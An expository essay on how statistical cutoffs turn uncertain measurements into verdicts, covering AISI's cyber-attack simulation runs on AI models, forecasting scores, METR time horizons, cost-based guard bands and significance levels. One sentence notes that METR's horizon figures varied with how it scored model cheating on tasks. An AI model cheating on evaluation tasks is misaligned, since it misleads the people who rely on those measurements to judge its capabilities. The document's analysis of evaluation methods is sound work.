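AISI did not set a pass mark. If a developer added safeguards to any model that finishes at least half the time, the measured rates alone would put safeguards on the newer Mythos Preview but not on GPT-5.5, even though both intervals include 50%. A model with a true rate of 50% would finish 6 or more of 10 attempts 38% of the time, and 3 or fewer 17% of the time. With ten runs, the interval excludes 50% only if the model succeeds 0, 1, 9 or 10 times. Showing that a model with a true rate of 60% is above the cutoff would take about 150 runs.

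The two versions of Mythos Preview have the same pair of scores, so these runs alone don't show that the newer version is better either. AISI's other evidence was that the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before.

Counting only completed attacks discards information about how far the other attempts got. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which in April was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress through them. Such scores can distinguish between models using fewer runs, but checking a limit on completed attacks still requires counting them.

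Ten runs are enough to show that all three models can complete the attack, but they would be far too few to show that a model that never finished is safe. After ten failures, a success rate as high as 26% is still plausible, and an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate. After five failures, the plausible rate is as high as 45%. In April, AISI had run several older models only five times at its full budget of 100 million tokens.

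Cost limits how far testers can narrow these intervals. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run with the full token budget costs about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $25,000, and the 2,995 needed for a limit of 0.1% would cost about $255,000. All those runs would attack the same simulated network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They would give a precise estimate of the success rate on that network, but the rate against a well-defended company could be much lower. AISI also expects success rates to rise with budgets above 100 million tokens.

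## What does a cutoff do to a forecast that resolves yes or no?

Forecasting contests and prediction markets also turn quantities into yes-or-no verdicts. Nobody can score an answer to "Will Congress do a good job?", so the Astral Codex Ten post *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* proposes asking instead whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026.

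A forecast of this kind answers a question of the form "will X exceed c by date d?", where X is a quantity and c is the cutoff. The organisers later compare the measured value of X with c and *resolve* the question to yes or no. The date is also a cutoff, because an event that happens a day late does not count.

### The Brier score

Organisers often score these forecasts with the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability of yes, and o is 1 when the question resolves yes and 0 when it resolves no, then

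Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the approval rating is equally likely to be anywhere from 37% to 47%. Seven of those ten points lie above 40%, so the forecaster gives a 70% chance that the rating will exceed 40%. If the rating comes out at 40.1%, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it comes out at 39.9%, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. The forecaster was about equally right about public opinion in both cases. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to distinguish the two results.

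A second forecaster is certain that the rating will be between 45% and 55%, and so gives a probability of 100%. If the rating is 40.1%, this forecaster gets a perfect score of 0, even though the rating is almost 5 points below the predicted range.

The Brier score itself is *proper*, which *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) defines as meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by giving their true belief. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% would raise the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

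The luck of landing on one side of a cutoff averages out over many questions, but slowly. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average Brier score difference of only 0.01 per question. A test would need about 520 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the first forecaster is better. Questions that depend on the same figure are not independent, so one near miss can count against a forecaster several times.

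### Scoring the whole distribution

Organisers can instead ask how likely the forecaster thinks each possible value of X is, and use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is x or lower, y is the actual result, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at or above y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the squared term is the Brier score for a question with its cutoff at x. The integral adds up these scores over every possible cutoff. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) traces this equivalence to Matheson and Winkler (1976).

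If a forecaster considers every value from L to H equally likely and the result falls between them, the formula in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) simplifies to

CRPS = ( (y − L)³ + (H − y)³ ) / ( 3(H − L)² )

The table applies both scores to the two forecasters. (The second forecaster's results fall outside the forecast range, where the CRPS is the distance to the range plus a third of its width.)

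| Approval rating | Brier, forecast of 37–47% | CRPS, forecast of 37–47% | Brier, forecast of 45–55% | CRPS, forecast of 45–55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.1% | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0 | 8.23 |
| 39.9% | 0.49 | 1.27 | 1 | 8.43 |

The first forecaster's CRPS barely changes when the result moves from 40.1% to 39.9%, because the answer reverses only for cutoffs between those two values. The Brier score at each of those cutoffs rises by about 0.4, and they span 0.2 points, so the CRPS rises by about 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The first forecaster also has a much better CRPS than the second for either result.

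When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, as an equivalent formula in *Context is Key* (2024) shows. The CRPS has the same units as the quantity, here percentage points, so it can't be averaged directly with scores in hours or degrees. Forecasters also have to do more work, since they must describe a whole distribution.

### When one cutoff matters more than the others

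A city that must close a road when the river passes 4 metres needs the probability of exactly that event. The Brier score measures how good that probability is, while the CRPS gives equal weight to cutoffs the city doesn't care about. A *threshold-weighted* CRPS is a compromise:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² w(x) dx

The weight w(x) is large for cutoffs that matter and small or zero for the rest. If the weight is 1 above an approval rating of 40% and 0 below, the first forecaster scores 1.10 for a result of 40.1% and 1.14 for 39.9%. A result of 30% would also score 1.14, because with this weight the score does not depend on how far below 40% the rating falls. Putting all the weight at 40% would bring back the Brier score and its jump.

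Weather researchers use this score for heavy rain. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) tests forecasts of radar echo strength, measured in dBZ. Readings with no echo go down to −32.5 dBZ, and differences among readings too weak to mean rain dominated the ordinary CRPS. The researchers therefore raised every forecast and observed value below 10 dBZ to 10 dBZ before scoring. In a comparison of weighted scores in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022), only this score did not jump at the threshold.

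### Britain's vanishing recession

In 2012, official figures showed Britain in a "double-dip" recession, its second in a few years. A recession is usually defined as two quarters in a row of falling output. The figures showed three, and the first quarter of 2012 was the middle one, so without a fall in that quarter there would have been no second recession by this definition. Conway's *Britain's double dip recession close to being revised away* describes a revision that reduced that quarter's fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, or 0.083% before rounding.

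*There was no double-dip recession, says ONS* (Russell, 2013) reports that the Office for National Statistics revised the quarter again in June 2013, to no change. The construction industry had shrunk by 4% rather than 5.7%, according to HuffPost UK's *Double-Dip Recession Avoided, According To ONS*. With the middle quarter flat, no two consecutive quarters showed a fall. A forecaster who had given a double-dip recession a 70% chance would have scored 0.09 on the original data and 0.49 on the revised data.

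The update that removed the UK's double-dip recession also raised the estimates of lost output. BBC's *UK double-dip recession revised away* reports that the estimated fall in output during the 2008 recession went from 6.3% to 7.2%. The update also put output 3.9% below its earlier peak instead of 2.6%, according to IBTimes UK's *ONS*.

Under the CRPS, a change of 0.1 points in one quarter would have made little difference. But the score still depends on which version of the data the organisers use. The OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, notes that growth for 2012 was about zero in the first estimate and 1.4% in later data. A forecast of 1.4% would have looked badly wrong at first and exactly right a few years later.

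### Six thermometers for one year

The 2015 Paris Agreement made 1.5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels a well-known cutoff. It refers to an average over many years, but people also ask whether a single year exceeded it. The United Nations weather agency combined six datasets and estimated warming in 2024 at 1.55 ± 0.13 °C (WMO, 2025). UN Bahrain's *Confirmed* reports that four of the datasets put the year above 1.5 °C and two did not.

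A question asking only whether 2024 was above 1.5 °C would therefore resolve differently depending on the dataset. Averaging the six datasets gives a yes but leaves considerable doubt. If the margin of error is half the width of a 95% interval, the chance that the true value was above 1.5 °C is about 77%, and if it is a standard error, about 65%. Even after the year ended, the best answer was a probability, and WMO said that 2024 had "likely" exceeded 1.5 °C.

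The WMO was much more confident that 2024 was the warmest year on record. Comparing years is easier because an error in the estimate of pre-industrial temperatures shifts every year's figure by the same amount and cancels out.

### One point short of gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two AI systems together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's problems, according to Google DeepMind (2024), which built them. A gold medal required 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached that score. The systems got full marks on four problems and no points on the other two, so one point of partial credit would have brought them to the gold-medal cutoff.

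A forecaster couldn't have looked up the 29-point cutoff for gold beforehand, because it depends on how well that year's contestants do. In a year when the students did worse, 28 points could have won gold. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. People and AI systems find different problems hard, so a set of problems that suits students but not AI systems raises the cutoff while lowering the systems' scores. Anyone forecasting a medal has to predict both the cutoff and the system's score, and the errors in the two predictions combine.

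Even 29 points might have led to a dispute over how the question should resolve. The systems exceeded the contest's time limit, as Semafor reports, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. If the question's wording specified only "winning gold", it would have been unclear whether either was allowed.

In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president confirming that this was a gold medal score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that training had driven gains in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers, and that by November 2026 the central question was how far this progress carries over to work that is harder to check.

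### "At least 16 hours"

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon to be "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. To find that length for a strong model, METR needs long tasks that the model sometimes fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR gave no precise estimates above that length.

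An informal poll of METR staff by Nikola had already used a cutoff of exactly 16 hours. The 12 respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the best horizon would surpass 16 hours by the end of 2026, assuming METR was still reporting a similar measure. They put the chance that the question would have a clear answer at only about 60%. Together, these figures imply about a 41% chance of a clear yes, a 19% chance of a clear no and a 40% chance of no clear answer.

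METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" does not settle whether the horizon surpassed 16 hours, because a horizon of exactly 16 hours would fit the figure without surpassing the cutoff. A forecast of 68% scores 0.10 if the organisers count the figure as a yes and 0.46 if they count it as a no. The interval does not help them choose, since it extends from about half the cutoff to more than three times the cutoff. The figure also cannot settle whether the horizon surpassed a cutoff of 24 hours.

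Later measurements did not make such questions easier to resolve. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. In March, METR (2026) had described a recently corrected mistake in its calculations. It also found that most reasonable changes to the model used in those calculations would lower recent 50% horizons but often raise the 80% ones. A new analysis could therefore change a yes to a no on one question and a no to a yes on another.

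On 20 November, METR published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks raise the ceiling on the time horizons that can be measured, but a question from early 2026 that mentioned only "METR's time horizon" could now refer to either set of tasks.

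### Writing the resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules organisers use to decide a question's answer. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting site, recommend the "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who had seen the future could say definitively whether the criteria had been met. Someone who had seen all six temperature datasets could not answer "Will 2024 be above 1.5 °C?" without knowing which dataset counted.

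According to its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus assumes a question is about the "true answer" unless the author stresses otherwise. Naming a dataset as the source may therefore not be enough. An author who wants its figure to decide the question has to write that the figure is final even if other evidence contradicts it.

Rounding can also decide a close case. If an agency publishes growth to one decimal place, a fall of 0.04% appears as zero, so the published table may show no fall in output even though the underlying data do. Manifold's prediction market *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* handles values exactly on a boundary with the rule "Left bounds inclusive, right bounds exclusive." When a trader asked whether exactly 6 hours would count in the range from 4 to 6, another pointed to the rule and answered no.

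For the 16-hour question, the criteria could be:

- Source: the highest 50% time horizon for any model on METR's own page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.
- Version: the figure for the Time Horizon 1.1 set of tasks, as the page shows it at noon UTC on 31 December 2026. Later corrections do not change the answer.
- Rounding: the figure as METR publishes it, with no further rounding.
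- Ties: exactly 16 hours counts as a yes, and so does "at least 16 hours".
- Fallback: if METR no longer publishes a figure for that set of tasks, the question is void and nobody gets a score.

Other choices would also be reasonable. Manifold's question used the most comprehensive set of tasks METR reports. This follows the best available measurement, but the question's meaning can change while people are forecasting. No list covers everything, and *Systematizing Epistemics* describes an alternative where authors state general principles in advance and a procedure for settling details as they arise. That takes less work beforehand but leaves more to judgment once the result is known.

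Asking about several cutoffs makes any one close call less important. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has 18 cutoffs, and in early 2026 traders' probabilities ran from 98% for more than 6 hours to 5% for more than 50 hours. If the final figure were 15.9 hours instead of 16.1, the score for those probabilities on the 16-hour question would be 0.50 instead of 0.08, but the average over all 18 questions would rise only from 0.10 to 0.13.

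Some of Manifold's cutoffs are also too close together. They include 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 hours, which are only about 5% apart, and METR (2026) had cautioned in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Bunching the cutoffs also gives that narrow range extra weight in the average score. Cutoffs at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours would better suit a measurement with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

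## How should the costs of error shape the decision near a cutoff?

A wrong verdict on a product or an AI model can do real damage, and a false pass is rarely exactly as harmful as a false fail. OIML says that in most real applications, people use a cost analysis to choose an acceptable risk, then calculate the acceptance limit that achieves it.

### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Let p be the probability, given the reading, that the true value is beyond the limit. A pass is then wrong with probability p and a fail is wrong with probability 1 − p, so

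expected cost of a pass = p × C(false pass)

expected cost of a fail = (1 − p) × C(false fail)

The tester should withhold the pass when the first cost is higher than the second, which happens when

p > C(false fail) / ( C(false fail) + C(false pass) )

The decision depends on the costs of a false pass and a false fail only through their ratio. The contaminant with a legal limit of 10.0, a standard error of 0.2 and a reading of 9.8 had a 16% chance of being over the limit. Suppose a false pass costs 19 times as much as a false fail. Measured in false fails, the expected cost is 0.16 × 19, or about 3, for passing the sample and 0.84 for failing it, so the laboratory should fail it. It should pass the same sample if a false pass costs less than about 5.3 times as much as a false fail.

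Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive this rule for approving factory processes and convert it into a guard band. With normal errors and no prior information, the results for the contaminant are:

| Cost of a false pass, in false fails | Highest acceptable p | Guard band in standard errors | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 10.0 |
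| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 9.83 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | 9.74 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 9.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.33 | 9.53 |

The 95% guard band is therefore right when a false pass costs 19 times as much as a false fail, and simple acceptance is right when the two errors cost the same. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) treats ordinary guard bands as implicit approximations to this rule, so any guard band implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. A guard band of two standard errors, for example, implies a ratio of about 43. Police who issue a ticket only when they are 99.9% sure treat a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as letting a speeder go.

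The costs can be rough estimates, because the guard band widens slowly as the cost ratio rises. Going from a ratio of 19 to 100 moves the acceptance limit by only 0.14 units. Jiang and Yang suggest a ratio of at least 20 for safety-critical parts, 5 to 10 for mass-produced consumer goods and about 1 for cosmetic features. Estimates for a catastrophe could differ far more widely. A ratio of 1,000 requires a guard band of 3.1 standard errors, and a width that large depends heavily on whether the errors follow a normal distribution.

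### What the tester knew beforehand

The probability p should account for anything the tester knew before the measurement. If a normal distribution also describes that knowledge, the best estimate is an average of the earlier expectation and the new reading, each weighted by the inverse of its variance.

Suppose past samples from one supplier had true values averaging 9.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A new reading of 9.8 then gives a best estimate of 9.64, and the chance that the sample is over the limit falls from 16% to about 2%. With a cost ratio of 19, the sample passes. If another supplier's samples averaged 10.0 with the same spread, the same reading would give a 19% chance, and the sample would fail. Using the suppliers' records lowers the average cost of errors but can lead to different verdicts for the same reading, so a regulator who has promised equal treatment may not be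 able to use them.

Kaur applies the same rule to safety tests in which a model never fails. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The developer should release the model only if the clean result multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by no more than

τ = 1 / ( L × prior odds that the model is unsafe )

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. A developer then needs 915 trials without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The developer would need 458 if the prior odds were 10 to 1 that the model was safe, and 1,372 if they were 10 to 1 that it was unsafe. Because L and the prior odds are multiplied together, a tenfold disagreement about the odds that the model is unsafe has the same effect as a tenfold disagreement about how much harm an unsafe model would do.

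### If harm grows smoothly

In one of Jiang and Yang's simulations, a factory process has a true quality exactly at the cutoff, and an inspector estimates it from 32 parts. A false pass costs 20 times as much as a false fail. With the cost of one false fail as the unit, the expected cost is 8.05 under simple acceptance and 0.53 under the cost-based rule, a reduction of 93%. But Jiang and Yang count every approval as a false pass here, although by their own definition a process exactly at the cutoff should pass. Under that definition, the expected cost would be about 0.60 for simple acceptance and about 0.97 for the cost-based rule, so simple acceptance would cost less.

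This happens because the calculation uses a *jumping loss*, in which a false pass causes the same loss however far the item is beyond the limit. Jiang and Yang chose it over more complex losses for simplicity. With a *smooth loss*, the loss grows with the distance from the limit, so passing a sample at 10.01 does almost no harm.

To compare the two on the same numbers, suppose the legal limit is the point at which the material's benefits and harms balance. Under the smooth loss, the cost of a wrong verdict is proportional to the true value's distance from 10.0. The two losses agree at a distance of 0.4, where a false pass costs 19 and a false fail costs 1. The table gives the expected cost of simple acceptance:

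| True value | Chance of a wrong verdict | Expected cost, jumping loss | Expected cost, smooth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 16% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 9.99 | 48% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 10.01 | 48% | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| 10.2 | 16% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10.4 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the jumping loss, the expected loss is highest just over the limit, whereas with the smooth loss it is close to zero there and peaks at a true value of about 10.15, where errors are still fairly common and do noticeable harm. If harm really does increase smoothly, many of the reversals that make close verdicts look arbitrary do little harm.

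The smooth loss also changes the best acceptance limit. The laboratory should compare the sample's expected excess over the limit with its expected shortfall below it, giving the excess 19 times the weight. This gives a guard band of 1.14 standard errors and an acceptance limit of 9.77, compared with 9.67 for the jumping loss. The usual guard band of 1.645 standard errors would be justified only if harm over the limit counted about 80 times as much as waste below it.

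Economists reach a similar result without assuming that they know nothing about the true value beforehand. They calculate *regret*, the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it causes (*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, 2026), and choose the rule whose largest regret over all possible true values is smallest. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a one-sided test at the 0.05 level fits this approach only if one error counts about 102 times as much as the other. At the 0.01 level, the figure is about 970, whereas the jumping loss gives 19 and 99 for the two levels.

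*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example of how ignoring the size of a loss can increase regret. Wrongly adopting a new treatment would shorten patients' lives by two thirds of a year on average, and wrongly keeping the old one would shorten them by four years. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second, so its worst regret is 0.20 × 4, or 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates reduces the worst regret to 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 years.

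### When a close call is still costly

Some consequences change abruptly at the cutoff. Water with slightly too much mercury may do little extra harm, but a contract may let the customer refuse the whole shipment. In a case like Joseph Smith's, a small difference in IQ can separate a death sentence from a life sentence. The loss used in the decision should then include that abrupt change for the person or company affected, even if the underlying quantity varies smoothly.

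People may also assume that a pass and a fail indicate different kinds of thing. Two models that score 79% and 81% on a test of dangerous skills are almost equally able. But if the first is labelled "below the threshold", users who see only the label may assume that it lacks the ability and cause harm by dropping precautions that would make sense for both models.

The argument from smooth harm also requires the *true value* to be near the limit, but the tester knows only that the *measured value* is near it. Suppose the contaminant reading is 9.9. With a standard error of 0.2, the sample has a 31% chance of being over the limit, and the expected excess is 0.04 units, counting samples within the limit as zero. If the real error is five times as large, the chance rises only to 46%, but the expected excess rises about ninefold, to 0.35 units. For AI models, weak elicitation can create an error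 this large, and treating the result as a close call would then be a serious mistake.

### Paying for another measurement

If a repeat is possible, the tester can compare its price with the expected saving:

1. Calculate the expected cost of the best verdict on the present reading.
2. For each result that a second measurement could give, find the best verdict on both readings together and its expected cost.
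3. Average those costs, giving each result its probability, and subtract the average from the cost in step 1.

The table applies this to the contaminant, using the jumping loss, a cost ratio of 19 and a second measurement as precise as the first. All costs are given as multiples of the cost of one false fail.

| Reading | Best verdict now | Expected cost of that verdict | Most that a second measurement is worth |
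|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | Pass | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 9.67 | Pass or fail | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 9.8 | Fail | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 10.0 | Fail | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 10.2 | Fail | 0.16 | almost 0 |

A repeat measurement is worth most at the acceptance limit of 9.67, where passing and failing the sample have equal expected costs. It is worth little at the legal limit, because one more reading would seldom be low enough to justify a pass. If a repeat costs a tenth as much as a false fail, the laboratory should retest samples that read between about 9.55 and 9.9.

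Repeating the measurement works best when repeats are cheap, fast and have independent errors. A second reading from the same badly calibrated instrument is worth less than the table shows, and a different method may be more useful.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, propose that researchers report the break-even price of a follow-up study, which they call the *A-value*. They set the loss from a wrong decision equal to the size of the policy's effect, as in the smooth loss, and guard against the worst case, so they need no prior information. The calculation uses only the estimate, its standard error and the precision of the follow-up, which they suggest setting equal to that of the first study.

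Two studies with the same p-value can have different A-values. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 and an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 1 both have p = 0.32, but the first has an A-value ten times as high. In the second study, an effect so small that its direction is in doubt would also be too small to matter much.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the method to 42 evaluations of programmes that give people cash, assuming that each programme would cost $10 million to roll out. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean was $310,000, so a few uncertain programmes accounted for most of the value of further research. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, only three programmes would justify one. The method leaves out the benefits that people lose while they wait for the follow-up, so it suits policies that will last much longer than the delay.

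### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed sequential testing with a likelihood ratio in the 1940s. The method works for common failures as well as rare ones, and *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to AI agents. In its example, an agent should succeed at least 90% of the time, and a rate of 80% is unacceptable. The ratio is

probability of the results at 80% / probability of the results at 90%

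Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. If α is the acceptable chance of failing a 90% agent and β is the acceptable chance of passing an 80% agent, the rule is:

- pass if the ratio falls to β / (1 − α)
- fail if it rises to (1 − β) / α
- otherwise, run another trial.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the boundaries are 0.105 and 18. An agent passes if its first 20 trials are all successes and fails if its first five are all failures. In a mixed run, each failure cancels about six successes. If the agent's true rate is 80% or 90%, the test takes on average a little over half of the 109 trials that a fixed-length test needs. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of those true rates.

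The saving is smaller for an agent whose true rate lies between the two rates. An agent with a true rate of 85% needs more than 80 trials on average, occasionally far more, and passes about half the time. A sequential test is therefore best when each trial is expensive and most candidates are clearly good or clearly bad. The tester also needs enough budget for an occasional long run, or a plan that limits the number of trials.

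Repeating a test informally until the item passes resembles Wald's test, but only a pass can stop it early. Suppose a contaminant sample has a true value of 10.1 and the laboratory uses simple acceptance. The sample passes a single test 31% of the time, but 84% of the time if the producer may submit it up to five times and keep the first pass. With the 95% guard band, the same retesting would raise the pass rate for a sample exactly at the legal limit from 5% to 23%. Wald's test avoids this because every bad result stays in the ratio, and enough of them end the test with a fail.

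Some newer methods let the tester stop at any time without naming two success rates in advance. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence interval designed to hold at every sample size at once, and testing stops as soon as the whole interval is on one side of the limit. The drawback is that this interval is wider than an ordinary one. After 400 questions, by the paper's formula, it would extend 8.6 points either side of the buyer's score of 81%, compared with 3.8 points for the ordinary interval.

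*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to failures nobody has seen yet. Testing stops when an upper bound on the chance of a new failure drops below a chosen limit, and the method controls the risk of stopping too early. The simplest version requires test inputs drawn independently from a fixed source, so its guarantee does not extend to users who send different kinds of inputs.

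### An inconclusive verdict needs a default

If another measurement is too expensive or would take too long, the tester can decline to decide. This third option has a cost too, such as the time of the person who has to deal with the case. When both errors cost the same, *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a paper on quantum measurement, gives a simple rule. The tester should report the likelier answer only if its probability is at least

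1 − C(no verdict) / C(error)

If both kinds of error cost the same and declining to give a verdict costs a tenth as much, the tester needs to be at least 90% sure of a verdict to give it. If the errors have unequal costs, the tester compares the expected costs of passing, failing and declining. For the contaminant with a cost ratio of 19, suppose declining costs half as much as a false fail. The sample should then pass at readings up to about 9.61, fail at 10.0 or above, and be reported as inconclusive in between. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the general condition that declining must have a lower expected cost than either verdict. In this example, declining never meets that condition if it costs more than 0.95 times as much as a false fail.

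After an inconclusive verdict, the sample is still either held or shipped. Someone has to choose that default in advance, and the choice determines who benefits when the evidence is weak.

Busany (2026), in *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables*, states a default for software that contains AI models. A new version replaces the old one only if it is better by a set margin and meets its safety limits, and if the evidence is weak, the old version stays. In a worked example, the required gain in accuracy is 1 percentage point:

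| Version | Gain in accuracy (interval) | Safety evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points (1.2 to 2.8) | Rate of biased answers 3.8% to 6.2%, limit 5% | Fail |
| 2 | 0.5 points (−0.3 to 1.3) | Safe | Defer |
| 3 | 1.8 points (1.1 to 2.5) | Within limits | Pass |

Users get the old version after either "fail" or "defer", but the team keeps collecting data about the new one only after "defer". The evidence on version 1's bias is also inconclusive, since its interval includes the limit, but Busany fails that version. Uncertainty about safety therefore counts more against a version than uncertainty about accuracy, much as some AI developers apply stronger safeguards when they can't rule out a danger.

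This default works well when the old version is known and acceptable. It works less well when there is no old version, or when keeping the old version does harm, as in the example of the treatment worth four years of life.

### Two cutoffs with restricted use between them

The decision can also have more than two levels. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, September 2026) proposes such a system for companies deciding whether to use an AI tool. Each measure has an *outer* cutoff, the minimum for any use, and a stricter *inner* cutoff for use without extra controls. A company may use a tool that falls between them with closer review or for fewer tasks, and commits to reaching the inner cutoff by a set date. If each step changes the consequences half as much as a plain pass-fail verdict would, a reversal at either cutoff does about half as much harm.

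The system compares the cutoffs with the less favourable end of the confidence interval instead of the score itself, which takes a lot of data. In a pilot at a large bank, two AI models drafted credit reports, and graders measured the share of the bank's mandatory policy points that a verification step caught. The outer cutoff was 75% and the inner "above 80%". Llama 4 scored 95%. Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80%, so on the scores alone it was limited to conditional use.

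The pilot had recorded no sample sizes or intervals, and Ali and colleagues call the distinction meaningless without them. Their planning formula gives a sample size of about 200 items when the cutoffs are 5 points apart, but at that size a score of 80% has an interval of about 74% to 85%, which contains both cutoffs. Their algorithm would reject the tool and flag the sample as too small, whereas they describe the system as requesting more samples instead of giving a verdict. These are consistent if the tool is rejected by default until the extra results arrive. An interval narrow enough to fit between the cutoffs would require about 1,000 items.

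A tool must also meet the cutoff on every measure, so one with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent measures would pass all six only 74% of the time. Ali and colleagues accept this lower chance of passing for a bank and advise setting cutoffs only for measures linked to a serious harm.

Graded responses are best when partial use is possible and the restrictions really reduce the harm. They are less useful for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Restrictions also cost staff time, and their effect needs measuring too. Ali and colleagues estimate the errors that remain after human review as

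remaining errors ≈ error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

Llama 4 made unsupported statements in 3.2% of sentences. If reviewers caught 70% of them, about 1% of sentences would still contain one. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch less than 70% in fluent drafts with citations, and that this share falls as drafts improve and reviewers find fewer errors. They propose measuring it by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

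## Should fixed cutoffs be kept, moved or abandoned?

A cutoff based on the consequences of a wrong verdict differs from case to case, but many fields use a single cutoff for every case. In much of science it is the 0.05 significance level. Statisticians disagree about whether to lower it, let researchers choose it, stop using it or keep it. AI developers now face a similar choice about their capability thresholds.

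### Lowering the level to 0.005

In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Benjamin, Berger and 70 colleagues proposed that a claim of a new discovery should need a p-value below 0.005. They would call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive", and journals could still publish them.

Their main concern is how many significant results are false:

share of significant results that are false = αk / (αk + power)

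If researchers test ten hypotheses with no real effect for each one with a real effect, and the power is 80%, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the share of significant results that are false from 38% to 6%. The lower level also makes it harder to get a significant result by trying several analyses. With five independent tests of useless drugs, the chance of at least one significant result falls from 23% to 2.5%.

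Benjamin and colleagues also looked at two projects that repeated published experiments. Original results with p-values below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. The rates were 50% and 24% in psychology, and 85% and 44% in experimental economics.

But a lower cutoff only moves the borderline zone. With a cutoff of 0.005, p-values of 0.004 and 0.006 would get different verdicts, although their z-scores differ by only 0.13 standard errors. The new cutoff would also fall almost exactly on the expected z-score of a trial planned for 80% power at the 0.05 level. Without a larger sample, such a trial would succeed only half the time, and two identical trials would disagree 50% of the time instead of 32%. Samples about 70% larger would restore the 80% power and the 32% disagreement rate.

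### Justifying the level for each study

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied in *Justify Your Alpha* that no single significance level suits every study. They saw too little evidence that the 0.05 level is a leading cause of failed replications, and they warned that larger samples would leave less money for repeating studies. They want researchers to choose and explain a level for each study and to stop using the label "statistically significant".

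The formula partly supports them. In a field where half the hypotheses are true (k = 1), 6% of significant results are false at the 0.05 level, the same share as at the 0.005 level when k is 10. If that field moved to 0.005, it would need larger samples and would benefit much less than a field where k is 10.

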